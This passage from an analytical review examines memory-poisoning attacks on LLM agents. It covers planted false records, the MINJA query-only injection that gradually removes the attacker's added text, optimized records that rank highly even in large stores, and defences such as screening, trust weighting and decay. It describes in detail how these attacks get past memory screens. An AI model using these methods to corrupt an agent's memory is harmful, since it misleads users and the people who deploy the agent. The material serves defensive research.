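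Several things may explain this result. The false answer appeared three times, and Schuster and colleagues found with repeated tables that extra copies of a claim sway models even when they add no support. The false answer also came first in the list, and it answered the question directly, while the genuine record may have needed interpretation. If the false exchanges carried later dates, the model may have taken them for updates. Every poisoned question had three false records of the same form, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. A run with one false record per question, and another with the retrieved records in random order, would help separate them.

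Even without an attack, extra retrieved text made the model less accurate on questions that require adding up facts from several sessions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% with 15 retrieved records to 67.7% with 30 and 61.3% with 50, because the model counted things that didn't belong in the total.

Karunanidhi attributes the 35% of the memory's value that survived to the model's willingness to abstain. This is hard to reconcile with another run in the same paper, in which 96.2% of answers were abstentions and accuracy was 4.2%, because abstaining on a question that has an answer gets no credit. It seems more likely that the model sometimes believed the genuine record.

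All these numbers come from one memory system, one embedding model (the encoder behind the similarity search) and one answering model. Yang and colleagues filled five other memory systems with chat histories from the same benchmark and found lower accuracy in three of them. But they planted instructions rather than false answers to the test questions, so their results don't confirm the size of the fall in accuracy in Aegis.

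### Why screening refused none of the 360

Aegis screens a record before storing it. The first stage checks length and format, and the second looks for secrets such as passwords and card numbers. The third applies fixed rules for phrases that try to override the model's instructions. The fourth uses a language model to classify the text, but only if it comes from an untrusted source, is going into shared memory or has already been flagged. Karunanidhi marked the false exchanges as coming from an untrusted source. Aegis stored all 360 of them, an injection success rate of 100%.

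The same pipeline is reasonably good at catching hidden instructions. It flagged 83.2% of the indirect prompt injections in a public test set and 74.1% of the direct ones. The 83.2% was measured with the language model switched on, a set-up that had a false-alarm rate of 3.5% on harmless text full of suspicious words. The first three stages alone had a false-alarm rate of 1.5% and caught 62.0% of the indirect injections, all through the secrets detector, which reacted to strings shaped like credentials. Karunanidhi's abstract pairs the 83.2% with the 1.5%, although the two numbers come from different set-ups.

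Karunanidhi argues that a better screen wouldn't have helped. A false exchange about playlists differs from a true one only in the number. To reject it, the screen would need access to the fact that the user has 20 playlists, and a system that already had this fact wouldn't need the memory.

I would put the limit slightly differently, because the argument applies fully only to private facts. A language model could detect that Sydney is not the capital of Australia if the developer asked it to look for falsehoods as well as attacks, but it can't verify on its own how many playlists a stranger has. The memory store may contain that number, and a consistency check at write time could detect a conflict with the older record, but the conflict alone doesn't show which record is right. LongMemEval has 78 questions about facts that changed during the conversation, where the newer statement contradicts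 the older one and is correct.

Screens block more poison when it is more conspicuous. In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how often a single planted record made an agent behave as the attacker wanted. The rate averaged 45.4% across ten models with no defence and 12.1% when a language model judged each record before storage. A typical record in that test is a notice that a company's production service has moved to a new web address, which belongs to the attacker. Gao and colleagues also set their adjustable screens strictly, aiming to keep 85% of harmless records, whereas Aegis refused only 0.09% of ordinary exchanges (109 of 124,462).

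*SAFE-Mem* (Dash et al., 2026), a benchmark that covers a broader set of attacks, reports almost no benefit from using a language model to sanitize content. Attack success fell from 26.7% to 24.2% when the agent used GPT-5.6 Terra, and from 49.8% to 48.2% when it used GPT-4o mini. The share of attacks that reached the memory store didn't change.

The agent's own model can also screen out false information when it decides what to save. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested six current models as a back-office assistant reading documents that contained planted details, such as a false payout account. Some documents contained a blunt instruction to ignore an earlier setting, while others just stated the new value. The five hosted models saved something from 34 of 290 blunt documents (12%) and 132 of 250 plain ones (53%). Llama 4 Maverick, the one open-weight model, saved something from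 every planted document.

This caution didn't always separate false content from true. GPT-6 Luna saved something from 37 of the 50 plain planted documents but nothing from the eight documents that gave a legitimate payout account.

*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested screening on ordinary conversations, with no attack. In one set-up, a language model judged each retrieved record separately and dropped those it didn't trust. It dropped 2.2% of the records, nearly always wrongly: a blind audit of 50 drops found grounds in the text for only 2. The drops caused no detectable loss of accuracy, with a margin of about three points either way, so a filter of this kind may do little harm to accuracy when there is no attack.

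### Why a small bonus for trusted sources did nothing

Even if Aegis doesn't recognize a false record on arrival, it can rank the record lower at retrieval. Every record has a trust level based on the channel it came through, not on whether it is true. The user's own conversations count as internal. Web pages, tool results and messages from other agents count as untrusted. In the main experiment, only the false exchanges were untrusted.

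Leaving out some smaller terms, such as one for a record's age, Aegis ranks records by

$$\text{score} = w_s \cdot s + w_t \cdot \tau,$$

where $s$ is the record's similarity to the question and $\tau$ is 0.7 for an internal record and 0 for an untrusted one. The weights $w_s$ and $w_t$ set how much similarity and trust count. An untrusted record beats an internal one when its lead in similarity is larger than

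$$\frac{0.7\,w_t}{w_s}.$$

Aegis shipped with $w_s = 0.60$ and $w_t = 0.15$. With these weights, the false records needed a lead of $0.7 \times 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.175$ to stay ranked above the genuine evidence. They led by 0.32, so the bonus was too small to reverse the ranking. Karunanidhi then tried $w_s = 0.45$ and $w_t = 0.35$, which raised the required lead to 0.544.

Suppose the genuine playlist record has a similarity of 0.50 and the false one 0.82, which keeps the measured gap between them. The table also includes an internal record about a different topic, with a similarity of 0.30, and the score the true answer would get if it had come from an untrusted source. Karunanidhi tested only two settings of the weights, and the table adds a column for weights halfway between them.

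| Record | Similarity | Score, shipped weights | Score, halfway | Score, larger bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer, internal | 0.50 | 0.405 | 0.438 | 0.470 |
| False answer, untrusted | 0.82 | 0.492 | 0.431 | 0.369 |
| Something else, internal | 0.30 | 0.285 | 0.333 | 0.380 |
| True answer, untrusted | 0.50 | 0.300 | 0.263 | 0.225 |

With the shipped weights, the false answer wins. In the experiment, the bonus moved a genuine record into first place for 13% of the questions, but all three false records stayed in the prompt every time. The agent answered 38 questions correctly, compared with 36 with no defence. If the bonus had no effect, a gap at least that large would still occur about 80% of the time ($p = 0.80$).

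The larger bonus puts the true answer ahead, and accuracy rose to 47.5%. But it also puts an irrelevant internal record ahead of a true answer from an untrusted source. Karunanidhi tested this by removing the poison and marking the genuine evidence as untrusted. Accuracy was 85.8% without the bonus. When the bonus was added, the agent retrieved no evidence for any of the 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4.2%, which is lower than under the attack.

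A third test was more favourable to the defence. Karunanidhi marked the poison as untrusted, along with harmless records that made up 18.7% of the store and included no evidence. The larger bonus then raised accuracy from 31.7% to 70.0%. Karunanidhi notes that this is a best case, because the bonus also filtered out much irrelevant text and no useful records were marked as untrusted.

Karunanidhi concludes from these results that no setting of the bonus is usable, because any weight that stops the attacker also shuts out all untrusted content. Two tested settings are weak evidence for a claim about every setting, but the halfway column also supports it. In that column, the true answer scores barely above the false one, and a true answer from an untrusted source already scores below the irrelevant record.

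Some untrusted content still gets in with the larger bonus, though. In the main experiment, an average of 1.3 of the three false records took places among the 15 retrieved, while honest evidence from untrusted sources, which nobody had phrased to match the question, never got in. Karunanidhi reasons that the bonus shuts out untrusted content altogether, because an untrusted record would need a similarity above 1, the maximum, to beat an internal record with a similarity of about 0.5. But it takes 15 such internal records, not one, to keep an untrusted record out.

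Another scoring rule had a similar weakness. Gao and colleagues multiplied each record's relevance by a weight for its source, for example 0.4 for tool results and 0.3 for messages from other agents. This lowered the success rate of single planted records only from 45.4% to 43.7%, but it lowered the success rate of attacks spread over several records, which the agent has to retrieve together, from 51.7% to 17.0%. Their agents retrieved three records at a time, so a lower weight may move a single harmful record from first place to third without removing it from the prompt, whereas an attack spread over several records fails if one of them drops out.

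### Labels in the prompt, and a cap nobody has tested

Karunanidhi used trust levels only for ranking. The prompt usually contained the genuine evidence as well as the poison, so showing the model which was which might have helped. Motwani tried this in the back-office simulation. Without labels, between 2% and 93% of the planted items later caused a wrong action, depending on the model. With a visible source label on every record, the rate was 0 to 1% for four models, 15% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 67% for Llama 4 Maverick. The failures occurred when the model had no trusted record to rely on. In all 990 cases where a model had both a trusted and an untrusted record in view and used one of them, it used the trusted one.

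That is encouraging for memories like the one in Aegis, but Motwani's planted texts were simple templates, and the software found records by exact topic, so the prompt never included the loosely related records that a similarity search can return. Even with no attack, labels also lowered the share of requests that Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed without consulting the user from 100% to 75%, partly because it kept asking about legitimate details that had arrived by email.

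Karunanidhi proposes capping how many of the retrieved records can be untrusted. An attacker's records could then never exceed the cap, however high their similarity scores, but some untrusted evidence could still be retrieved. Karunanidhi acknowledges having neither built nor tested this.

A cap of two places in 15 may not be enough, because two of the three false records would still reach the model. The larger bonus left even fewer, 1.3 on average and almost never in first place, and accuracy still recovered to only 47.5%. If the true answer also came from an untrusted source, it would compete with the false records for the two places the cap guarantees to untrusted records, and it would lose on similarity.

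It also depends on correct labels, and memory systems often lose track of where a record came from.

### A dose curve for biased evaluators

Karunanidhi tested a single dose. Liu (2026), in *Memory Contagion*, raised the contaminated share of a memory in steps up to 100%, but the contamination was evaluator bias, not false facts. An evaluator scores an agent's answers, and a biased one might favour long answers or answers that cite authorities. If the agent stores the answers that scored best, a later agent that reads them may pick up the same habits, even if every stored answer is true.

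In Liu's experiment, a first agent wrote four answers to each question and stored the one that the biased evaluator liked best. A second agent then answered questions with five retrieved records in its prompt. Liu compared its answers with those it gave from a clean memory, using

$$\Gamma = W_1(P_{\text{biased}},\, P_{\text{clean}}).$$

Each $P$ is the distribution of evaluator scores for the second agent's answers, and $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which the scores in one set must move to turn it into the other. For two sets of equal size, this is the average gap between scores of the same rank. If the clean scores are 2, 4 and 6 and the biased ones are 3, 5 and 10, the gaps are 1, 1 and 4, so $\Gamma = 2$. $\Gamma$ is zero when the two sets are identical and positive otherwise, so it doesn't show whether the answers got better or worse.

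The units of $\Gamma$ are unclear. Liu defines clean scores as lying between 0 and 1, and the authority bias can add at most 1 to them, so $\Gamma$ for that bias should never exceed 2. The published values go up to 23. Liu presumably used some other scale, so only the relative sizes can be interpreted, and the values can't be converted into lost accuracy.

| Contaminated share of memory | $\Gamma$, length bias | $\Gamma$, authority bias (one run) | Share of retrieved records that were biased (length bias) |
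|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 0.23 |
| 0.4 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 6.1 | 11.2 | 0.77 |
| 0.8 | 7.9 | 23.0 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 9.7 | 16.8 | 1.00 |

The authority curve comes from one exploratory run. It peaks at 23.03 at a share of 0.8 and falls to 16.80 at 1.0. Liu suggests that the model may correct itself when all its memories lean the same way. However, when Liu repeated the authority test 15 times under controlled conditions, $\Gamma$ was 0.00 every time, so any explanation is premature until someone reproduces the peak.

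The length curve is more believable and rises fairly steadily. Liu reports "no observed safe threshold" because there was an effect even at the lowest share tested, a fifth of the memory. The curve therefore can't show what happens at 1% or 2%. The effect sizes are also unreliable. For a fully biased memory, the study gives $\Gamma$ for length as 6.8, 9.7 and 13.2 in different places. The biased answers in memory averaged 298 words and the clean ones 290, a very small difference to produce any effect.

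In Liu's memory, the biased share of the retrieved records roughly followed the biased share of the store. Long and short answers to the same questions match a new question about equally well, so the search was unlikely to favour either. Karunanidhi's false records were written to match the question, and made up 1.2% of the store but 20% of the prompt. The same percentage of contamination in the store can therefore lead to very different percentages in the prompt, so the two experiments' store percentages are not comparable.

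The length effect also appeared in only one model, DeepSeek-Chat. Under the same conditions, $\Gamma$ was 0.00 for the newer DeepSeek V4-Pro in three runs and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one run. Liu suggests upgrading the model as the simplest remedy. That may work for borrowed habits of style, but Claude Sonnet 5, which is newer than Sonnet 4.6, lost 55 points of accuracy with three false exchanges per question.

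## Repeated injection into a memory that already holds correct records

An agent that has worked for months holds many correct records, and some may concern the same subject as a false one and compete with it for places in the prompt. Karunanidhi's false exchanges were chosen over correct records despite making up only 1.2% of the store, but they matched the test questions more closely than the genuine evidence did. The MINJA attack, and a later attempt to repeat it in a memory that already held records, show what happens when correct records match the question better.

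### False records planted through ordinary questions

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* that a user with no write access to an agent's memory can still add false records to it. Their attack, MINJA, needs a memory store that all users share. The agent saves each question with the reasoning that answered it, and later retrieves the records of similar questions as worked examples.

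The attacker asks an ordinary question about patient A, with added text that leads the agent to look up patient B instead. The attacker then repeats the question with less and less of the added text. The agent retrieves its own earlier answers as examples, so it keeps making the same substitution. The last record in memory pairs a normal question about A with reasoning that leads to B, and the agent may retrieve it when someone else asks about A.

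Dong and colleagues tested a medical-records agent, a shopping agent and a quiz agent. Each task had nine substitutions, and for each one they mixed 15 attack questions with 50 harmless ones, or 10 with 30 for the quiz agent.

| Task | What the attacker wants | Model | Injection success rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records (MIMIC-III) | Another patient's data | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
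| Hospital records (eICU) | Data on another drug | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Online shopping | A different product | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Online shopping | A different product | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Quiz (MMLU) | An answer four letters too far along | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| Quiz (MMLU) | An answer four letters too far along | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

An injection counted as successful when the agent answered an attack question with the attacker's reasoning. The medical and quiz agents store everything they do. The shopping agent stores only purchases that satisfied the user, who in this case is the attacker.

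The attack also lowered average performance on questions it wasn't aimed at, by less than two points in the medical and shopping tasks and by 10 points in the quiz. The quiz agent retrieved five examples per question, and even for questions unrelated to the attack, an average of only 3.2 were harmless. When Dong and colleagues varied the number of examples, accuracy fell by 11.1 points with two, 10.0 with five and 4.4 with eight. Each average covers about 90 questions, so the difference between five and eight examples is about five answers.

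They also varied the number of harmless questions while keeping the attack the same. These are the attack success rates for three substitutions per task:

| Harmless questions | Patients (MIMIC-III) | Drugs (eICU) | Shopping (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 68.9% | 95.6% | 98.9% |
| 50 | 61.1% | 87.8% | 97.8% |
| 75 | 44.4% | 82.2% | 96.7% |
| 100 | 31.1% | 88.9% | 97.8% |

Harmless records more than halved the attack's success rate on MIMIC-III but barely affected it in the other tasks. Dong and colleagues suggest that MIMIC-III questions are short and similar across patients, so a harmless question about another patient can look much like the victim's. Questions about a particular drug or product probably have fewer harmless questions that closely resemble them.

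In the MIMIC-III task, false records could make up 42% of even the largest store (75 of 179). The attacker asks each of 15 attack questions in five versions, which can leave 75 false records. The other 104 records come from 100 harmless questions and the agent's four starting records. The harmless questions never mentioned the victim, so they added no correct records about the subject under attack.

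### A re-test with six earlier records

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the attack on a medical-records agent that already had correct records about the victim. They used one victim, one substitute patient and one test question about the length of the victim's last stay in intensive care. They varied the attack text in 50 ways.

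In the baseline, the store was empty, the attacker asked two attack questions, and the agent retrieved up to three records. The populated store began with six correct records. Four covered general medical questions, and two covered questions about the victim that differed from the test question.

Sunil and colleagues had three hypotheses about the attack:

| Hypothesis | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
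| Correct records about the victim lower both injection and attack success | Empty store or six correct records | Attack success fell sharply for both models |
| More attack questions raise both | Two or four attack questions | No significant change for either model |
| Retrieving more records raises attack success but leaves injection success unchanged | Three, five or ten records | Attack success rose for both models, and injection success also rose for GPT-4o mini |

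The rates for the two models were:

| Store and records retrieved | GPT-4o mini: attack success | GPT-4o mini: reported injection success | Llama-3.1-8B: attack success | Llama-3.1-8B: reported injection success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, up to three | 62% | 100% | 52.94% | 100% |
| Six correct records, three | 6.67% | 26.67% | 0% | 99.95% |
| Six correct records, five | 20% | 50% | 13.33% | 93.94% |
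| Six correct records, ten | 38% | 100% | 27.27% | 97.87% |

Six correct records cut the attack's success on GPT-4o mini by about 90% and stopped it completely on Llama. All six were added together, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from the two records about the victim. The sample size is also unclear. The reported success rate of 6.67% can't come from 50 runs, since three successes would be 6% and four would be 8%.

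Sunil and colleagues give no separate figures for the comparison between two and four attack questions. However, their results for different retrieval numbers, which seem to come from runs with four attack questions, include a 6% success rate for GPT-4o mini with three records retrieved. That is almost the same as the 6.67% with two attack questions.

They attribute this to the search method. The agent ranked records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. A correct question about the same patient may differ from the test question by only a few words, while an attack question contains at least one extra sentence. Adding more attack questions doesn't help the attacker if they all rank below the correct ones.

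This also limits what the re-test shows about MINJA. Dong and colleagues searched by meaning, planted up to 75 records per substitution in the MIMIC-III task and removed all the added text by the final version. The re-test used two or four attack questions, and in the published example even the shortened question keeps some added text. The results show that a few correct records can defeat a small, clumsy attack. Sunil and colleagues go further and argue that real hospital systems, with millions of records, would be very hard to attack this way. That depends on how many of those records closely match the question, which can't be known from the total.

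### Why an agent can store nearly every injection and still answer correctly

Llama had an injection success rate of 99.95% but an attack success rate of zero. Sunil and colleagues use "injection success" in two senses, which partly explains the mismatch. For Llama, they describe it as the agent accepting and storing the attack. For GPT-4o mini, they say the rate fell to about a quarter because the agent selected the false records less often for the prompt, which makes it a retrieval rate. Llama may therefore have stored almost every false record but rarely retrieved one.

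The GPT-4o mini figures give a rough estimate of how often the attack succeeds once the agent has retrieved a false record. If the attack can only succeed after such a retrieval, this rate is the attack success rate divided by the retrieval rate.

| Store and records retrieved | A false record reached the prompt | Attack succeeded | Success when one reached the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, up to three | 100% | 62% | 62% |
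| Six correct records, three | 26.67% | 6.67% | 25% |
| Six correct records, five | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| Six correct records, ten | 100% | 38% | 38% |

Correct records seem to have protected the agent by keeping false records out of the prompt and by reducing the effect of those that got in. The second effect is clearest in the last row, where a false record was in the prompt every time, as with the empty store, but the attack succeeded 38% of the time instead of 62%. Sunil and colleagues suggest that the model copies the pattern in the correct examples. This fits the evidence from repeated tables and trivia questions that models tend to follow whichever answer appears more often in their context.

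A memory system can also lose the false claim when it stores a record. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, adapted MINJA so that the false content arrived in tool results. Across 12 combinations of agent and memory system, the false claim survived storage in only 58.3% of cases. When it did survive, the attack usually succeeded. The agents retrieved something derived from the false content in 87.6% of cases but acted on it in only 48.2%. Zang and colleagues take this gap as evidence that agents often ignore what they retrieve, but their retrieval rate includes records that had lost the false claim.

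### Three doses in one count

In the re-test, success on GPT-4o mini rose from 6% to 38%, although the number and share of false records in the store apparently stayed the same. If each run started afresh, the four attack questions added four false records to six correct ones, so false records always made up 40% of the store. Only the number of retrieved records changed. When it was ten, the agent retrieved the entire store.

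The number of false records, their share of the store and their share of the retrieved records can therefore move independently. The Harlow example makes this easy to count. Suppose that every record about Harlow's payment terms matches the question equally well and outranks everything else. With $f$ false records and $c$ correct ones on the subject, the average number of false records among the $k$ retrieved is

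$$k \times \frac{f}{f+c},$$

as long as there are at least $k$ records on the subject. Records about anything else don't appear in the formula.

| Memory | Number of false records | Share of the store | Average share of the retrieved records |
|---|---|---|---|
| After round four, one correct record on the terms | 4 | 2.0% (4 of 204) | 80% (4 of 5) |
| The same, plus 1,800 records on other subjects | 4 | 0.2% (4 of 2,004) | 80% (4 of 5) |
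| After round four, plus 15 more correct records on the terms | 4 | 1.8% (4 of 219) | 20% (1 of 5) |
| 40 false and 160 correct records on the terms | 40 | 10.0% (40 of 399) | 20% (1 of 5) |

Adding 1,800 unrelated records cuts the false records' share of the store to a tenth and leaves the prompt unchanged. Adding 15 relevant correct records hardly changes their share of the store but cuts their share of the prompt from 80% to 20%. The last row has ten times as many false records as the row above but the same average prompt.

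The number of records retrieved also matters. If the memory holds four false and 16 correct records on the terms, retrieving ten instead of five leaves the average false share at 20% but raises the chance that at least one false record reaches the prompt from 72% to 96%. That increase matters much more for a model that a single false record can mislead than for one that follows the majority.

Real searches don't treat all these records equally, as Karunanidhi's false exchanges showed, but a model of accumulated exposure still needs a definition of dose.

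### Stores of 500 and 3,000 records

Ten records are too few to represent a memory in real use. Gao and colleagues tested larger stores with their MemPoison benchmark, a set of 1,227 attacks. Some use a single harmful record, some spread the harm over several records that look harmless on their own, and others plant a record that has no effect until a particular situation arises. Of these attacks, 661 target a preference and only 277 target a fact, so the results measure errors of behaviour more than wrong answers to factual questions.

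A fixed rule compares the words of each response with the correct and the poisoned behaviour. Across ten models with no defence, the attacks succeeded in 62.55% of cases. Attacks using the dormant records succeeded most often, at 76.72%. Without poison, the same models responded correctly 94.40% of the time. When Gao and colleagues deleted the planted records and ran the search again, more than 90% of the poisoned responses became correct, which is good evidence that the records caused the errors.

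They then gave two memory systems, Mem0 and MemGPT, a history of 50, 200 or 500 harmless records. About 90% of these came from other domains, and none closely resembled the test case. Going from 50 records to 500 lowered attack success by 11 to 25 percentage points, but attacks still succeeded 38.6% to 44.4% of the time. The larger store also crowded out useful records, and accuracy without poison fell by 1.4 to 7.6 points.

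On Mem0, they also compared two search methods. Dense search ranks records by meaning alone, while hybrid search combines meaning with keywords. Weighting the published rates by the number of cases of each type gives these overall attack success rates:

| Harmless records | Qwen3-32B, hybrid | Qwen3-32B, dense | GPT-5, hybrid | GPT-5, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 63.4% | 37.8% | 67.8% | 39.4% |
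| 200 | 51.7% | 28.3% | 54.7% | 30.2% |
| 500 | 38.6% | 20.7% | 43.1% | 21.4% |

Increasing the store from 50 harmless records to 500 reduces a single false record's share from about 2% to 0.2%, but attack success falls by less than half. Switching from hybrid to dense search in the smallest store protects the agent about as much as making the store ten times larger, and it raises accuracy without poison, whereas enlarging the store lowers it. Planted records may share more keywords with the question, but Gao and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

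Zang and colleagues' own attack was harder to dilute with other records. They used copies of memory systems to refine the planted text automatically, then tested it on agents whose stores included the correct answers. As the store grew from 100 to 3,000 records, the agents stored the false claim just as often but retrieved it somewhat less often. The largest fall in retrieval, in one of four set-ups, was from 99% to 77%. At 3,000 records, the attack still succeeded 59% to 69% of the time. An attacker who can test searches in advance can write a record that ranks highly in a store of almost any size, so these results are closer to a worst case than to the effect of an accidental falsehood.

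A false claim can also be diluted before the agent stores it in memory. When Zang and colleagues increased the number of items the tool returned from one to ten, attack success fell from 71–76% to 47–52%. The agents preserved the false claim less often when they had more text to summarize.

### When retrieving more records helps the attack

The larger studies give some support to Sunil and colleagues' third hypothesis. In Gao and colleagues' tests, attack success rose with the number of retrieved records, most steeply for attacks that need several records in the prompt at once. In Zang and colleagues' tests with 1,000 harmless records, attack success rose from 34–39% with one retrieved record to 67–73% with five, and levelled off beyond that.

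*MemPoison: Bypassing Selective Memory Mechanisms to Plant Backdoors in LLM Agents* (2026), which is unrelated to the other work called *MemPoison*, reports that a single poisoned record ranked first more than 95% of the time, even among 7,000 harmless ones. Once the agent retrieved more records than the attacker had planted, the extra ones were all harmless and the attack became less successful. The quiz agent in Dong and colleagues' study also lost less accuracy when it retrieved eight examples than when it retrieved two.

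These findings are compatible if the outcome depends on how the false records rank. A longer list adds false records when they rank below the correct ones, as in the re-test, but it can only add other records when the false ones already rank at the top. A developer therefore can't choose a safe number of records without knowing where false ones tend to rank. In Karunanidhi's results, longer lists also made the agent less accurate on some questions even without an attack.

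### Trust scores that fade with age

Sunil and colleagues also built a defence that scores each candidate record between 0 and 1 for trust. The score depends on whether the agent's code is safe and relevant to the question, whether the answer is correct, and on checks for phrases typical of the attack. The agent stores only records that score highly enough. A record's trust score then falls with age, and the agent ignores any record below a threshold when it searches. Among the rest, it prefers records that are both similar to the question and trusted.

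The test of this defence used 101 attack questions and was run once with GPT-4o mini and once with Gemini 2.0 Flash. In each run, the same model acted as both the agent and its guard.

| | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate records | 23 | 151 |
| Rejected | 23 | 69 |
| Highest score among the rejected | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Stored | 0 | 82, all with a score of 1.0 |
| Attack records among those stored | 0 | 54 |

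With GPT-4o mini, the memory contained no attacks because it stayed empty. With Gemini, about two thirds of the stored records were attacks, all of which had the highest possible trust.

No threshold could have separated Gemini's 54 attack records from its 28 harmless ones, because they all had the same score. Sunil and colleagues conclude that the thresholds need careful calibration, but that would not have helped here. The guard also had an advantage that deployed agents lack, because part of its score came from comparing answers with the dataset's answer key.

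Gao and colleagues adapted both parts of the defence, the input filter and the memory filter, and first calibrated them on harmless records. Attack success fell from 62.55% to 30.82% with the input filter and to 27.27% with the memory filter, while accuracy without poison fell by less than two percentage points. Calibration can therefore keep the filters from leaving the memory empty, although more than a quarter of the attacks still succeeded. To measure how an empty memory affects accuracy, they also tested a filter that rejected every update. Attack success was 3.70%, but accuracy on questions that depended on a legitimate update was 2.20%.

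Sunil and colleagues expected attacks to weaken as records aged and lost trust, but neither of their runs tested this. GPT-4o mini stored nothing that could age, and the Gemini records all kept a score well above the threshold.

Lowering trust with age is also flawed in principle, because it affects true and false records alike. Suppose that trust halves every 30 days and the agent ignores any record below 0.5. A correct record with an initial score of 1.0 drops to 0.35 after 45 days, so the agent ignores it. A false record added yesterday with the same initial score is still at 0.98. Dong and colleagues make a similar point about MINJA, where the attacker can plant records just before the victim asks.

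Zang and colleagues tested a search that gives older records less weight. Without it, their attack succeeded in 67–73% of cases. With it, the rate after 100 further sessions was 57–66% if the new records were about other subjects, and 49–59% if they were about the same subject and so competed with the false ones. Detecting and merging contradictory records was a stronger defence, which lowered the rate to 41–48%.

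Fading, which penalizes older records, works against repeated injection only if correct records keep arriving. If someone adds a new false record every round and nobody restates the truth, the false records are always the newest, so the penalty makes the correct one harder to find.

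## Irrelevant and outdated records compared with false ones

A memory store can lower accuracy even if every record in it was true when the agent saved it. Suppose Harlow Paper gave customers 45 days to pay, then cut this to 30 in March. An agent that relies on a record from February will get the due date wrong, just as it would with a planted false record. A record of Harlow's current delivery address is irrelevant to the due date, but it contains no wrong answer for the agent to copy.

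### Many old values for one fact

In psychology, proactive interference occurs when something a person learned earlier makes it harder to recall something newer. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested for this in about 35 language models. Each prompt contained a stream of values for 46 keys, such as "visual art" or "landform". A model might read that visual art is Braque, then Pollock, then Basquiat, then seascape, with changes to other keys in between. At the end, it had to give the latest value of every key. All the values were in the prompt, so the result didn't depend on a memory search.

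The number of values per key, which Wang and Sun call the update count, ranged from 3 to 400. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line against its logarithm:

$$A(n) \approx a - b\,\log_{10} n$$

Here $A(n)$ is the accuracy after $n$ updates, and $b$ is the number of percentage points lost each time the number of updates increases tenfold. Accuracy therefore falls about as much from 2 to 20 updates as from 20 to 200, although the second step adds ten times as many old values.

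Wang and Sun plot these curves without tabulating them, but they do describe the endpoints for medium-sized models, those with 50 to 150 billion parameters. These models started with perfect accuracy and, with one exception, had fallen to 0% by 400 updates. A straight line from 100% at 3 updates to 0% at 400 loses 47 points per tenfold increase, which gives these estimates:

| Updates per key | Old values competing with the latest one | Estimated accuracy |
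|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 20 | 19 | 61% |
| 200 | 199 | 14% |

The nearest update counts Wang and Sun tested were 3, 24 and 197. The figure for 2 updates is based on the assumption that a model with perfect accuracy at 3 would also have it at 2. Models above 150 billion parameters lost accuracy more slowly and were still fairly accurate at 400 updates, while the smallest models lost accuracy fastest.

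Most of the wrong answers were old values of the right key. With few updates, a model tended to choose a value from just before the latest one. With more updates, it chose older values, and eventually it also gave values that had never appeared in the prompt.

A longer stream also means a longer prompt, so Wang and Sun ran a second test with prompts of constant length. Every prompt contained at least 125 updates for each of the 46 keys, and only the number of keys the model had to report varied. Llama 4 Maverick got nearly 100% right when it had to report two keys and less than 5% when it had to report all 46. This shows that prompt length alone doesn't explain the errors. It also makes the curve less useful for predicting how agents will perform, because a user who asks when Harlow's invoice is due needs only one value.

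Accuracy also depended on the order of the updates. When all the updates for one key came one after another, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a threshold that differed between models, then dropped abruptly to almost zero.

Instructions to ignore the old values did little. Telling a model to forget everything it had read about a key raised accuracy by less than 10 points at 100 updates, and the wrong answers then tended to be values from just before that instruction. Models with a reasoning mode did no better in three of four comparisons. Inserting an invented exchange late in the stream, in which the assistant had already answered a question about the earlier values, helped more. With it, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it normally did at 30 to 45. But this makes the model disregard everything before the exchange, so it doesn't suit an agent that still needs some of its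 older records.

An agent that retrieves five or fifteen records will rarely see 199 old values of one fact, so the relevant part of the curve is the left end, where the losses are small. The right end applies more to assistants that put every memory in the prompt.

### Why the first value is easier to recall than the latest

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *Transformers Remember First, Forget Last*, ran almost the same test on 39 models, but after the same stream of updates they sometimes asked for the first value of each key instead of the latest. Errors on the first value measure retroactive interference, in which later material disrupts the recall of earlier material.

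| Value requested | Average accuracy, 3 updates | Average accuracy, 300 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Latest | 94% | 3% |
| First | 94% | 25% |

An earlier version of the paper reported accuracy on the latest value as 85% and 2%, which doesn't change the comparison. In that version, the models still recalled the first value 96.3% of the time after 50 updates. Accuracy fell only after that, to 74.5% at 100 updates and 43.5% at 200.

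All 39 models had more trouble with the latest value than with the first. People usually show the opposite pattern in comparable experiments. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that the first values have more influence because every later part of the prompt can draw on them, but they didn't test this inside any model.

The averages hide large differences. Chattaraj and Raj give each model an endurance score, which is its accuracy averaged over the logarithm of the number of updates. By their formula the highest possible score is about 188, and these are three models' scores as a percentage of that maximum:

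| Model | First value | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 99% | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95% | 91% |

Wang and Sun concluded that transformers, the type of network behind all these models, are inherently weak at resisting interference. Claude Opus 4.5's results make that hard to believe, at least for weakness as severe as Wang and Sun observed.

The two studies also disagree about the effect of model size. Wang and Sun found that larger models were better at giving the latest value, but Chattaraj and Raj found that size helped only with the first value. Wang and Sun's result is more credible because they limited the analysis to open models, whose sizes are public. Chattaraj and Raj had to estimate the sizes of proprietary models, and they list GPT-5-nano with the same 2.5 trillion parameters as GPT-5.

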